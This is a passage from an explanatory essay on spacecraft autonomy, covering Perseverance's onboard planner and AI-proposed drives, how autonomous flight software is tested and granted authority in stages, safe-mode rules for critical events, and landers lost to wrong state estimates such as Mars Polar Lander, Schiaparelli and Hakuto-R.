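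Chien thinks the largest benefit is that the rover finishes multi-day campaigns sooner because it needs fewer days just to recharge, but he gives no figure. Before the planner entered service, Verma and colleagues estimated that it could cut energy use by up to 20% and let the rover complete campaigns of driving and arm work in 25% fewer days. In their 2025 talks, Gaines, Waldram and Chien report better efficiency but give no measured percentage to compare with either estimate.

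The planner was in control on sol 1215, when Perseverance collected the "Sapphire Canyon" sample, which contains possible signs of ancient microbial life. The mission evidently trusted the planner with some of its most important work, though the rover might well have collected the sample under the old method too.

### What went wrong

Between October 2023 and early 2025, the mission filed 159 anomaly reports, 25 of them connected with Simple Planner. Waldram explains that this category covered almost everything new in operations, and that far more of the problems were caught on the ground than on the rover.

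Six reports described failed activities. Waldram attributes three and a half of these to heating data and the scripts that prepared it, one and a half to the planner's flight software, and one to a ground procedure, apparently splitting one case between two causes. The heating scripts were new and still needed manual review, which left room for human error. Wrong models were also the most common cause of anomalies on Earth Observing-1.

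Gaines counts five reports that involved flaws in the flight software, and the rover lost an activity in two of them. In one, the planner failed to schedule the activity, though the software flaw was only part of the cause. In the other, ground operators activated a plan in an unusual way, through a radio relay, and a flaw caused the software to reject the plan file. In some milder cases, an activity did not run at its expected time, but the planner fit it in later.

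By September 2025, no anomaly had forced the mission back to fixed sequences. Operators had returned to them only by choice, during solar conjunction and a flight software update. This is a much stronger record than Remote Agent's 35 hours, and it comes from real operations. However, Waldram says regularly using both methods would have meant training people in two systems and risking more commanding errors. The team may therefore have put up with problems that would have ended a short experiment.

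### The AI-planned drives of December 2025

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes proposed by a generative AI model. Unlike the rover's onboard planner, the model ran on Earth. Human planners normally study the terrain and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, for the rover to reach in sequence. For these drives, JPL engineers gave that task to Anthropic's Claude (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and wrote the waypoints in the command language that human planners use.

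Before sending the commands to Mars, the engineers ran them through a simulation of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. Once the waypoints arrived, the rover's existing navigation software took over, according to Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days*. A NASA animation shows the paths this software compared during the second drive.

The rover's replanning authority was therefore the same as on any other drive. People could reject or correct the route before uplink, but nobody approves the Onboard Planner's changes before the rover acts on them. The main potential benefit was faster route planning. Buntz reports that engineers expected the method to halve the time they spent on it. Two successful drives show that the method can work, but they are too few to establish how often the model would propose a dangerous route or how much checking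 its routes would need.

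## How testing and gradual release decided how much authority to grant

JPL's engineers could inspect the AI-planned drives before sending them to Mars. They can't inspect the Onboard Planner's schedules in the same way, so they had to gain confidence in the planner beforehand. The teams behind Remote Agent and CASPER had faced the same problem, and on all three missions the difficulty of testing helped determine how much authority the software received.

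### Too many possible plans to test

A fixed command sequence is easier to test than a planner because engineers know which commands the spacecraft will issue and can run them on a simulator first. A planner writes a new schedule whenever events differ enough from its forecast, and each new schedule changes what can happen next. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports that Perseverance's planner ran 5 to 55 times a sol, averaging about 16. Even if each of 16 runs had only two possible results, the sol could unfold in 65,536 ways.

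The Earth Observing-1 team made a similar calculation for CASPER. It listed 38 quantities that could vary from test to test, such as whether an instrument was on or how long a ground station stayed in view. Even with only two values for each, there are 2<sup>38</sup> combinations, or about 275 billion. Each test took two hours, so one computer would have needed about 63 million years to test them all. NASA JPL says the team had time for about 2,400 runs.

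The team therefore had to choose a sample. It gave each quantity five values, from the lowest extreme to the highest. Changing one quantity at a time took about 150 cases. Testing every pair of values separately would have taken 17,575 cases, so the team planned to borrow a method from Remote Agent's tests. In that method, each case sets all 38 quantities and so covers 703 pairs of values. The team expected to need fewer than 100 such cases. It also ran tests with random values, including some in which the simulated satellite's condition changed unexpectedly.

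### Remote Agent's tests on the ground

Remote Agent's developers based their tests on the two scenarios they then planned to fly, varying the goals, the timing of faults and the responses of the flight software. The most realistic test equipment included spare flight hardware, but other teams needed it too, and it could not run faster than real time. On one of these testbeds, the team ran only 10 tests in four weeks. It ran most tests on its own cheap simulators, the fastest of which ran at seven times real time.

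According to Nayak and colleagues, the tests covered about 200 variations of the planner's goals and starting conditions, hundreds of likely hardware failures, and 20 system-wide scenarios. An automated tool could run them all in about a week, though people still had to study the results. The team repeated the tests after each major release and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months.

Remote Agent communicated with the rest of the flight software the same way on every platform, so the team expected a logic error to show up on a cheap simulator as well as on an expensive one. This seems to have been largely right, since six fault scenarios run on a more realistic simulator revealed no further bugs. The reasoning was much weaker for errors that depend on timing, like the one that later stopped the executive in flight.

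The planner had more problems. Formal tests in 1998 produced most of its 211 problem reports, but in early 1999 engineers came across new problems outside those tests and submitted 22 change requests. In most of these cases, the planner followed its rules correctly but kept undoing its choices until it ran out of time.

The formal tests had missed this partly because they assumed that turning the spacecraft took at most 20 minutes, when a real turn could take more than an hour. The late change from a six-day scenario to a two-day one also removed spare time between activities, which had helped the planner avoid dead ends.

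The test method covered every pair of values but not every combination of three, and one failure occurred only with a particular combination of the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation period, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. If each of these had only three possible values, there would be 27 combinations, and nine well-chosen cases would cover every pair. Those nine cases would have about a one-in-three chance of including a single failing combination. The real quantities could take any value within a range, so the chance of catching the failure was probably much lower.

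It was too late to redo the whole set of tests, so the team concentrated on when Remote Agent might have to make a new plan. They first designed the two-day scenario to avoid the combinations that caused trouble, then used their knowledge of the planner's model to find 25 boundary times at which the plan's structure would change. For example, a plan made just before a photo session might include the session, while one made just after would not. Plans made between two boundaries should resemble each other, so a few tests could represent many start times.

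The team ran 88 cases at, near or between these boundaries and found two more bugs. The results suggested that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible start times, or roughly 14 minutes in two days. Remote Agent would need only a few plans, so the risk was small, and the team prepared a procedure in case planning failed. However, the estimate depended on engineers having found all the important boundaries by hand, and it applied only to this scenario.

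From January 1999, developers also needed permission to fix a bug. They had to show a board of senior team members exactly which lines of code they wanted to change, and the board voted. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including 6 of the last 10. Each fix would have altered software that had already passed several rounds of tests, and the team had less and less time to repeat them.

Instead, the board often restricted the scenario to avoid the bug. This was sensible for a short experiment whose goals the team could choose, but it gave Remote Agent less freedom in flight than its design allowed. A routine mission could not rely on this remedy for long, because its goals would keep changing.

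### Earth Observing-1's phased activation

The Earth Observing-1 team gave its software more to do in stages. Chien (2005) lists these milestones:

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| March 2003 | The software detects clouds in images on board |
| May 2003 | The team tests the path for onboard commands |
| July 2003 | The satellite carries out commands that CASPER generated on the ground |
| August 2003 | The team tests loading and switching software |
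| October 2003 | The software takes a calibration image and sends it down |
| January–February 2004 | The software takes science images and sends them down |
| April 2004 | The software analyses images and triggers new observations |

The July 2003 test let people examine CASPER's output before the satellite acted on it. In the later flight tests, CASPER planned on board, but operators restarted the recorder's processor after each test to restore the original software.

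The team also tested decisions without letting the software act on them. In early trials, the software decided whether an image was too cloudy to keep, but a dummy activity replaced the deletion. The satellite then sent down both the image and the decision so people could check whether the decision was correct.

Flight tests were especially important because even the best ground testbeds had no science instruments and only simulated their responses. In flight, the instruments received commands several seconds later than expected, a serious delay for an image that takes eight seconds, so engineers changed the model so that commands went out earlier. The engineers had also run the image analysis mostly on much faster computers, so they had to guess how long it would take on the satellite and correct the figures after flying it.

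The testbeds could also create problems of their own. In several ground tests, the satellite's main computer reset itself when the autonomy software started a downlink. Engineers eventually reproduced the reset without that software and concluded that the testbed had caused it.

NASA JPL found that anomalies were generally more frequent after a new software release, so a period with few anomalies in one version was only partial evidence about the next. Chien says a new version typically required 100 system tests on workstations, and that investigating and fixing every problem could take several hundred runs. NASA JPL acknowledges that the software did not receive the full testing usual for routine operations, because the team had not intended it to run the satellite full-time. The software therefore gained more authority than the original test plan covered, and the team had to rely on flight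 experience in place of much of the missing testing.

### What the Perseverance team could prove and test

The formal tests of Perseverance's Onboard Planner began in October 2021, about eight months after the rover landed. By then its developers had proved that the planner always finishes, by showing that each part of the calculation works through a limited amount of input. Remote Agent's developers had no such guarantee. Their planner could use up its time limit undoing earlier choices and end without a plan, whereas the Onboard Planner never undoes a choice.

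They also derived a formula for how much work the planner has to do. Its largest term grows with the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the activities could make planning take up to about eight times as long. The proof and the formula cover whether the planner will finish and how soon, but not whether its heating tables are correct or whether it will fit in the activities scientists most want.

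Engineers had tested CASPER mainly with whole scenarios, but Reich and Chien considered this insufficient for a rover, whose surroundings and activities are less predictable than a satellite's. Most of the rover tests therefore examined one ability at a time, such as waking up, sharing the battery or switching from one plan to the next. Engineers tested heating by altering the temperatures in the simulation and the heating tables to force the planner into particular situations.

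The team completed 182 test cases and opened 59 problem reports. It ran most of the formal tests on a workstation simulator capable of eight times real-time speed, and used a full test rover for activities such as driving and taking pictures.

The team also converted plans that Perseverance had already carried out into the planner's format. Because it had plans from about 500 sols of conventional operations, it dropped a programme of Monte Carlo tests, which would have used many random variations. Reich and Chien say those tests would have been critical if the rover had used the planner from landing. Real plans contain combinations that a tester might not think of. But people had written these plans for fixed schedules with plenty of spare time, so they may have included too few of the tight schedules the planner would create.

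### Three trials on Mars and two releases

Waldram describes how the mission then increased the planner's control:

| Date | Place | What the planner controlled |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Test rover | Remote observations |
| November 2022 | Test rover | A wider range of activities, including its first drive |
| May–July 2023 | Mars, first trial | Dummy activities for about 30 minutes |
| May–July 2023 | Mars, second trial | Dummy activities, with communication windows, sleep and heating |
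| May–July 2023 | Mars, third trial | Real activities for a whole sol |
| August 2023 | Test rover | A rehearsal with the operations team |
| October 2023 | Mars, first release | Routine operations, with activities in a fixed order |
| Later | Mars, second release | Reordering, longer drives and optional activities |

The dummy activities did not move any of the rover's mechanisms. In the first trial, the planner started some activities early or late, stopped ones that ran too long, and then gave up control when its plan was deactivated. The mission had therefore practised switching the planner off before using it to run activities that moved hardware. The August rehearsal fully met every listed objective except heating that continued from one plan into the next, which it partly met.

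The first release fixed the order of activities, which made the rover's behaviour much easier to predict, because five unrestricted activities can run in 120 different orders. The mission tested the second release's features while operators were using the first. Waldram says that once operators trusted the planner, lifting the early restrictions became the main priority after urgent fixes, because those restrictions kept the mission from using much of what the planner could do.

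Lengthening activities and choosing between alternative versions of them are not the only abilities that the mission has decided never to use on Mars. Waldram also lists:
- optimising plans within a limit on data volume
- aiming for a preferred start time
- handling complex logical dependencies between activities
- pausing activities for radio contact with orbiters

In every case, testing the feature and preparing operators to use it required more effort than the benefit justified. The planner therefore has less authority than its software could support, and that decision did not depend on finding faults in the features.

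### How far a clean record goes

Chien reports that, by September 2025, the planner had run Perseverance for 656 sols without an anomaly that forced the mission back to fixed sequences. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its chance per trial is below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 656 sols, the upper limit on the chance of such an anomaly is about one in 220 per sol.

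That limit is reassuring if the worst likely result is a few lost days, but it is far too high for a failure that could destroy the rover. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 sols without a failure, or about 84 years.

The rule also assumes that future sols will resemble past ones, and wider authority makes that assumption less reliable. The first release provided good evidence about heating, sleeping and starting early, which the second release still relied on. It provided almost no evidence about reordering, because the planner had not been allowed to reorder activities.

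A race condition, like the one that stopped Remote Agent's executive, can make past runs a poor guide to future ones even if the planner's authority stays the same. A software update or a busier processor can change the timing, so an order of events that almost never occurred before may become common. Perseverance's 10,688 scheduling cycles are not 10,688 independent tests of timing if the same tasks usually run in the same order. Remote Agent's thousands of ground runs had the same weakness. A model checker addresses it more directly.

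Another approach is to calculate the probability that a plan is safe. Rommel, Hibbard and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Mission Planning for Space Operations*, do this for GRACE-FO, a pair of satellites that measure Earth's gravity and have a leak in their thruster system. Their model assigns probabilities to the possible results of each action. They accept a plan only if

Pr(the spacecraft never enters an unsafe state) ≥ 1 − *δ*,

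where *δ* is the largest acceptable risk. If *δ* is 0.01, the plan must have at least a 99% chance of staying safe.

This calculation can include outcomes too rare to appear in a few hundred tests, but only if they are in the model, which would not include a software deadlock. The published formula also appears to contain a mistake. At each step it uses the safest available action instead of the one the plan would choose, so it could overstate the plan's safety.

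A clean record is therefore most persuasive when a mistake with the new authority would do little harm. If Perseverance's planner mishandles an optional film of dust devils, the mission loses the film, but fault protection still protects the battery. The same 656-sol record would be poor grounds for letting the planner control a landing, which a spacecraft can attempt only once.

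## Safe mode and the exceptions made for critical events

Engineers tested Perseverance's planner for years before letting it reorder a day's activities, but far more spacecraft are allowed to abandon their plans altogether. Even at the bottom of Baker and Phillips' scale, a spacecraft may enter safe mode without approval from the ground. Missions grant this authority readily because a spacecraft in safe mode only secures power and communication and waits for instructions. But waiting can lose the mission during a critical event such as entering orbit, so engineers change the safe mode rules for these events.

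### From a bad reading to safe mode

Fault protection relies on monitors, which compare measurements with thresholds. For example, 2016 slides from Solar Probe Plus, the NASA mission now called Parker Solar Probe, describe a rule that applies when the spacecraft is in its operational mode and its power (voltage times current) falls below 350 watts.

One low reading is usually not enough to trigger a response, because sensors are noisy and a turn can briefly disturb them. Each rule also sets how long the fault must persist. Suppose noise makes 1% of readings too low, and a monitor takes one reading a second. Reacting to every low reading would cause about 860 false alarms a day. Requiring five in a row would reduce this to one in roughly 300 years, if the errors are independent. This would delay the response to a real fault by a few seconds, and a sensor stuck at a low value would still trigger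 the response.

JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide to practice on missions such as Voyager and Cassini, calls for independent measurements to agree before a drastic response, such as cancelling a critical sequence. It also recommends trying mild responses before severe ones. NASA's Pluto probe New Horizons launched in 2006 with 126 fault-protection rules. According to *The New Horizons Spacecraft* (2007), a rule could run commands to correct the fault, send a tone to alert operators, or put the spacecraft into safe mode.

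Morgan, in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, describes what would happen on the Saturn probe Cassini if one of its three nuclear generators shorted out:

1. The power system detects a drop in power that lasts longer than the permitted time.
2. It isolates all three generators, switches off everything non-essential, restores the voltage and turns essential equipment back on.
3. Once the main computer is running again, its fault protection checks each generator and reconnects the two that work.
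4. It then starts the safe mode response, which ends the command sequence, keeps the instruments off and switches to a low-gain antenna. This antenna is slow but doesn't need precise pointing.

JPL's guide requires a spacecraft to be able to stay in safe mode for at least two weeks. If the requirements conflict, protecting the hardware takes priority over receiving commands, which takes priority over sending data. Ground controllers have to diagnose the fault and restore normal operations, and fault protection is not allowed to resume an ordinary sequence that it has cancelled.

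Newer missions work in much the same way. *The Carruthers Mission Concept and Performance* (2026) describes a NASA observatory that responds to a serious fault by first pointing at the Sun and rolling slowly. It enters safe mode and switches off its payload only if necessary.

A spacecraft in safe mode waits for instructions, which doesn't help if it can't receive them. Cassini therefore had a countdown timer, usually set to several days, that restarted whenever a command arrived from Earth. If the timer ran out, the software treated this as a fault, entered safe mode, and waited 15 hours for the ground to make contact. After that it swapped pieces of radio equipment, pausing for five to seven hours after each set of changes, and eventually switched to the backup computer. It would repeat this cycle until a command got through.

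### What waiting costs

Safe mode is a regular part of spaceflight. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) used a database of 240 safe-mode entries on 21 spacecraft. Its fitted models give an average of 245 days between entries and about 56 hours for each recovery. At those rates, a spacecraft would spend about 1% of its time recovering, though this probably leaves out the time before the ground notices the problem. *Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems* (2020) puts the loss at 4% of normal operations, or about two weeks a year.

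Most missions can tolerate an interruption from safe mode because they get another chance to do the work. When Cassini entered safe mode in November 2010, engineers thought it unlikely to resume full operations before a flyby of Saturn's moon Titan on 11 November, but it had 53 more Titan flybys planned, according to JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft*. A mission loses more when the fault comes at a bad time. In April 2025, the Jupiter probe Juno entered safe mode about an hour before its 71st close pass of the planet and again 45 minutes after it. JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* says the spacecraft behaved as designed, including by switching off its instruments for the rest of the flyby.

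Spacecraft could recover some of this time by repairing themselves. *Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems* estimates that onboard diagnosis and planning could reduce the impact of about half of safe-mode entries, giving a space observatory an extra week of work per year. But the Air Force Safety Center's *Self aid in space* advises that a satellite in safe mode should not attempt to recover until ground controllers tell it to, though it notes that this advice can be controversial. *Space AI* (2025) takes a middle position, in which onboard software handles familiar faults and leaves ambiguous ones to ground controllers.

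An extra week a year is worth having, but there is still a strong case for waiting when a fault is unfamiliar. Engineers have time to investigate while the spacecraft is stable, and a repair based on a wrong diagnosis can make the problem worse.

### Cassini's arrival at Saturn

Cassini had to fire its engine to enter orbit around Saturn on 1 July 2004 (30 June in California). If it didn't slow down enough, it would fly past the planet. These times come from NASA's plan, the *Cassini Saturn Orbit Insertion Timeline*:

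| Event | Minutes after ignition | Time at Cassini (UTC) | Signal reaches Earth (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine starts | 0 | 01:12 | 02:36 |
| Saturn's gravity captures Cassini | 78 | 02:30 | 03:54 |
| Engine stops, as planned | 96 | 02:48 | 04:12 |
| Latest permitted stop | 106 | 02:58 | 04:22 |

Radio signals took 84 minutes to travel between Cassini and Earth, so Saturn would capture the spacecraft six minutes before controllers could see that its engine had started. If Cassini had entered safe mode early in the burn, a reply from Earth would have arrived 168 minutes later, after the time for the burn had passed.

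JPL's guide therefore reverses the usual priorities during a critical event, putting completion of the event ahead of the spacecraft's safety. Morgan explains that a fault response can run at the same time as the critical sequence if it would not interfere. If it would, the critical sequence waits for the response to finish and then continues, whereas fault protection would cancel an ordinary sequence. Engineers can also disable monitors that might stop the event because of a false alarm.

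Engineers can't disable every onboard response, though. Morgan gives the example of a valve that fails to close after helium has pressurised the fuel tanks. The pressure could become catastrophic before the readings reached Earth. Cassini's main helium regulator malfunctioned after launch, so engineers had to revise, during the flight, the onboard responses to high and low pressure.

The mission team also reduced the chance of an interruption by loading the critical sequence eight days ahead and keeping other activity to a minimum. Cassini could restart the burn with a backup engine, and the plan allowed the burn to end up to 10 minutes late, with later steps, such as closing the engine's cover, shifting to match.

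Controllers could only watch the burn. According to Spaceflight Now, Cassini would send a radio signal that carried no data, and changes in its frequency would show how quickly the probe was slowing. Astronomy later reported that the burn lasted 97 minutes and put Cassini in orbit. The burn apparently needed no restart, so its success is evidence of good preparation but did not test the spacecraft's ability to restart it.

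### New Horizons, ten days before Pluto

New Horizons could not enter orbit at Pluto and had only one chance to fly past, on 14 July 2015. Its team had put the most important observations into a single nine-day command sequence, due to start on 7 July. On 4 July, the main computer was writing this sequence to permanent memory while also compressing earlier data. *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015) reports that the two jobs together overloaded the processor. The spacecraft switched to its backup computer, entered safe mode and stopped its observations.

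Controllers lost contact with New Horizons at 1:54 pm Eastern time and regained it at 3:15 pm, according to SpaceRef's *New Horizons Spacecraft In Safe Mode* (2015). A timing flaw in the command sequence caused the interruption, and NASA concluded that neither the hardware nor the software had failed. JPL's guide does not require fault protection to guard against operators' errors, but the New Horizons rules did in this case.

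Signals took about four and a half hours each way, but the team had the nine-day sequence ready to start on time. The mission lost 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the flyby. None was essential, and some were lost because Alan Stern, the mission's lead scientist, chose to give up observations from millions of miles away so that the team could concentrate on preparing for the flyby.

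The same overload during the flyby would have had a different result. *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution* (Rogers and Flanigan) describes an "Encounter State" with its own fault rules, which applied from seven days before closest approach until two days after it. In this state, a computer reset or a navigation sensor failure would not suspend the sequence. The project manager, Glen Fountain, said the spacecraft would reboot and rejoin the timeline in about seven minutes.

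Rejoining the sequence would not recover the observations missed during those seven minutes. The team therefore scheduled at least two chances to meet each of the most important science goals, far enough apart that a reset would spoil only one. It also stored the sequence in permanent memory on both computers and rehearsed parts of the flyby in space in 2012 and 2013.

Before 7 July, the ordinary rules still applied. The team had set the start date early enough that, if the spacecraft entered safe mode just beforehand, they could still find the fault and restart the sequence before the essential observations. This part of the plan worked when the July fault occurred. A safe mode of the same length beginning on the morning of 14 July would have prevented the closest observations.

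### Akatsuki's interrupted burn at Venus

On 7 December 2010, Japan's Venus probe Akatsuki began a burn that should have lasted 12 minutes. Venus was blocking its signal to Earth, so controllers had no live view. The Planetary Society's *Akatsuki update* gives this timeline, based on briefings by the Japanese space agency JAXA:

| Seconds after ignition | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0–152 | Fuel pressure and acceleration slowly fell |
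| 152 | Acceleration dropped sharply and the probe swung by 42 degrees |
| 158 | The software switched to a different method of attitude control and closed a propellant valve, stopping the engine |
| 375 | The probe entered a safe mode |

Scientific American's *False dawn for Japan's Venus mission* gives a slightly shorter burn of 143 seconds. By either figure, the engine fired for less than a quarter of the planned time. JAXA's *AKATSUKI Venus orbit injection plan to be reviewed* (2010) confirmed that the probe had not entered the planned orbit.

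The software had let the burn continue while the pressure fell, so it was apparently the loss of attitude control that it reacted to. Engineers later traced the falling pressure to a valve in the fuel tank's helium supply pipe. Lorenz explains in *Back from the brink* that too little helium got through to push fuel into the engine at the proper rate.

Stopping Akatsuki's burn was probably right. Most of the burn remained, and firing the engine while the probe swung off course would have pushed it in the wrong direction. Cassini's rule of fixing the fault and continuing would have helped little, because Akatsuki had only one main engine, and restarting it would have meant using the same blocked fuel supply.

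*Akatsuki update, a day after the failure to enter orbit* (Lakdawalla, 2010) reported that the probe had survived in orbit around the Sun with 80% of its fuel left. Engineers expected another chance in about six years. SpaceNews reported doubts about whether the batteries, designed to last four years, would survive that long. They did, and Akatsuki entered orbit around Venus in December 2015 using its small thrusters. This outcome supports the decision to stop, although nobody could have counted on it in 2010.

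### Comparing the expected losses

Stopping makes sense when its expected loss is smaller than that of continuing. For a simple case with one bad outcome on each side, the condition is

*p*<sub>stop</sub> × *L*<sub>stop</sub> < *p*<sub>continue</sub> × *L*<sub>continue</sub>,

where each *p* is the chance of the bad outcome and each *L* is how much it would cost. In this invented example, losing the whole mission costs 100 points and losing a few days' data costs 1.

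| Situation | Expected loss from stopping | Expected loss from continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Routine observations, with a possible power fault | Certain loss of a few days: 1 | 5% chance of losing the mission: 5 |
| Orbit insertion, with the same fault | 90% chance of losing the mission: 90 | 5% chance of losing the mission: 5 |
| Orbit insertion with a failing engine, but a possible second attempt years later | 50% chance of losing the mission: 50 | 95% chance of losing the mission: 95 |

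The spacecraft should stop in the first and last cases and continue in the middle one, the orbit insertion. During routine observations, a 1% risk of losing the mission is enough to justify stopping. During the orbit insertion, continuing is better unless the risk exceeds 90%.

For spacecraft like Cassini, engineers judge these losses in advance and write the result into the fault rules, instead of having the spacecraft calculate them in flight. This is much easier to test but can be too coarse. For example, stopping Cassini's engine would have done far less harm after minute 78. Cassini would have escaped from Saturn if the engine had stopped before then, whereas a later stop would have left it in an unplanned orbit, and engineers on the ground would have had time to respond.

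## When an autonomous response acts on a wrong state estimate

Cassini's engineers could decide years ahead how its software should respond to a failing engine, but the response would help only if the software detected the failure correctly. A rule that suits the situation it was designed for can destroy a spacecraft in a different one. For example, a lander should stop its engines when it touches the ground, but if its state estimate is "on the ground" while it is still 40 metres up, the same rule makes it fall.

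Earth Observing-1 lost two image analyses and had a downlink delayed because of misread sensors. The spacecraft in this section were landing, approaching another satellite, firing a main engine or recovering from a fault, and their software acted before anyone on the ground could correct it. They all followed fixed rules rather than using an onboard planner, and their software mostly ran as written.

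### A false touchdown stored for a minute

Controllers lost contact with Mars Polar Lander when it arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) traces the probable cause to the sensors that detected touchdown. Each of the three legs had a sensor, and a signal from any leg could stop the descent engines. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or they might tip the lander over.

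The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and required two touchdown readings in a row, so one stray reading could not stop the engines. But when the legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, the jolt could set off a sensor for 5 to 33 milliseconds. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds never covers two readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always does. Between those lengths, it depends on when the readings fall, so a 16-millisecond signal has a 60% chance of covering two.

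The JPL Special Review Board describes how such a signal could stop the engines:

1. A leg unfolds and its sensor gives two touchdown readings in a row. The software stores "touchdown" for that leg.
2. The leg stops shaking. The sensor now correctly reads "no touchdown", but the software keeps the stored value.
3. About a minute later, the radar detects that the lander is 40 metres up. The software looks for broken sensors by checking whether any of them reads "touchdown" at that moment. None does, so they all pass.
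4. The software may now act on a touchdown. It finds the stored value and stops the engines.

The lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second when the engines stopped, and would have hit the ground at 20 to 22 metres per second. Engineers fixed the problem in the software for a similar lander planned for 2001 by adding one line of code that reset the stored value at every reading.

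Sudden increases in processor load had caused trouble on other missions, so the lander was required to read its sensors steadily from before it entered the atmosphere. The requirements also prohibited using the data until the lander was close to the ground, but someone left that rule out of the software specification, and nobody tested whether the software followed it.

Several tests came close to exposing the error. A leg test on 16 June 1997 produced the false signals two weeks before the software review, but the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend the review. In June 1998 technicians unfolded the legs with the landing software running, but a wiring mistake kept the sensor signals from reaching the software. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. The team also simulated a sensor stuck on "touchdown", and the software correctly ignored it, which gave the engineers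 some misplaced confidence.

Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 JPL experts listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure. They had no concerns after receiving a description of the software and its tests. The error became apparent only after the loss, when an engineer testing the 2001 lander pressed the touchdown button too early, released it, and saw the engines shut down anyway.

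The lander sent no telemetry during its descent, so this explanation is probable but unproven. In each of two tests of the 2001 lander's legs at Martian temperatures, at least one leg gave a signal long enough to stop the engines early. The tests are strong evidence that the software would have failed if the lander reached that stage in working order, but they don't show whether it got that far. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists loss of control and surface conditions beyond the lander's limits among the other causes the board considered plausible.

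### An altitude below the ground

The European test lander Schiaparelli transmitted data during its descent on 19 October 2016, so investigators know much more about its failure. The inquiry's chairman, Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, gives these times:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The lander triggers its parachute, and soon starts swinging |
| 14:46:19 | The radar switches on and correctly measures the distance to the ground |
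| 14:46:46 | The software starts using the radar data, despite a failed consistency check |
| 14:46:49 | The lander drops its back shell and parachute |
| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop, about 3.7 km above the ground |
| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 metres per second |

Schiaparelli tracked its orientation by adding up the rotation that its gyroscopes measured. When the parachute inflated, the lander briefly swung faster than the gyroscopes could measure. The sensor unit flagged this, and until the flag cleared, the software calculated orientation as if the lander were turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. The resulting estimate was off by about 165 degrees, which made the lander appear almost upside down.

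The team expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds. At 150 degrees per second, a rate seen in preflight simulations, that would have added an error of about 2 degrees. An error of 165 degrees at that rate would require the flag to last 1.1 seconds.

The radar measured distance along the lander's axis, and the software converted this to altitude:

altitude = distance × cos(tilt).

For a lander hanging straight down at an altitude of 3.7 km, the tilt is zero, its cosine is 1, and the calculated altitude is 3.7 km. With an estimated tilt of 165 degrees, whose cosine is −0.97, Schiaparelli's software would have calculated about −3.6 km.

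The altitude estimate of −3.6 km satisfied the rule for dropping the parachute, which applied below a certain altitude. It also satisfied the rule for stopping the thrusters, which depended on the lander's energy. By the usual formula, the energy per kilogram is *gh* + *v*²/2, where *g* is Martian gravity (3.7 m/s²), *h* is altitude and *v* is speed. At −3.6 km, the first term is about −13,000 joules, while even a speed of 100 metres per second adds only 5,000. The total was far below the threshold, so the thrusters stopped as soon as the software allowed. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* says they fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, and that the lander then activated its surface systems as if it had landed.

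An onboard check had found that the radar data disagreed with the motion sensor data for more than five seconds. But the designers had assumed that any disagreement would come from a faulty radar, and that the lander could not land without the radar. So after five seconds, the software used the radar data anyway and combined it with the wrong orientation. The software did not check the orientation itself, although echoes from the ground were good evidence that the lander was not upside down.

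Tolker-Nielsen calls the long flag the fundamental cause and says that a 15-millisecond flag would probably have allowed the landing to succeed. Nobody had recorded the flag's duration when the project accepted the unit. The inquiry also criticised the parachute simulations, which left out forces known from NASA missions, and the limited analysis of what could go wrong. This last criticism is probably the most important for later missions, because shortening the flag removes only one source of a wrong orientation estimate, and any other source could have caused the same crash.

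### A correct altitude rejected

The Japanese company ispace lost its first Moon lander, Hakuto-R Mission 1, on 25 April 2023 because the lander's software rejected a correct altitude reading. As the lander crossed the rim of Atlas crater, the ground beneath it dropped by about 3 km. Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129* that the laser rangefinder measured this correctly. But the reading differed from the software's own estimate by more than the permitted amount. The software classified the rangefinder as faulty and, according to an ispace statement quoted by Digital Trends, blocked its altitude data from then on.

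ispace had included this filter to protect the lander from a broken rangefinder, as Engadget's *Japan's ispace says Hakuto-R crashed because it got confused* explains. Without the rangefinder, the estimate reached zero while the lander was still about 5 km up, according to SpaceNews. The drop at the rim accounts for only 3 km of that error. The estimate had presumably drifted as well, with no measurements to correct it.

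Unlike Schiaparelli, the HAKUTO-R lander kept its engines running when its estimated altitude reached zero. It descended slowly until it ran out of propellant and fell, according to Gulf Business' *HAKUTO-R lunar mission results announced, here's what happened*. In lunar gravity, a 5 km fall takes about 79 seconds and ends at 127 metres per second.

The filter did not allow for a crater rim because ispace changed the landing site late. Deccan Herald reports that the team came to consider Atlas a more interesting destination. ispace (2023) says it made the change after the critical design review, which ended in February 2021, and that its simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. This mistake would have been easier to catch than Schiaparelli's, because maps of the Moon already showed the crater rim, whereas the forces on a parachute opening at supersonic speed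 are hard to model.

ispace's second lander, Resilience, crashed in June 2025. This time ispace attributed the loss to the rangefinder, which returned valid measurements too late for the lander to slow down enough. The company had been right to worry about a rangefinder fault on the first mission, even though its protection against one caused the crash.

### Stopping a spin that did not exist

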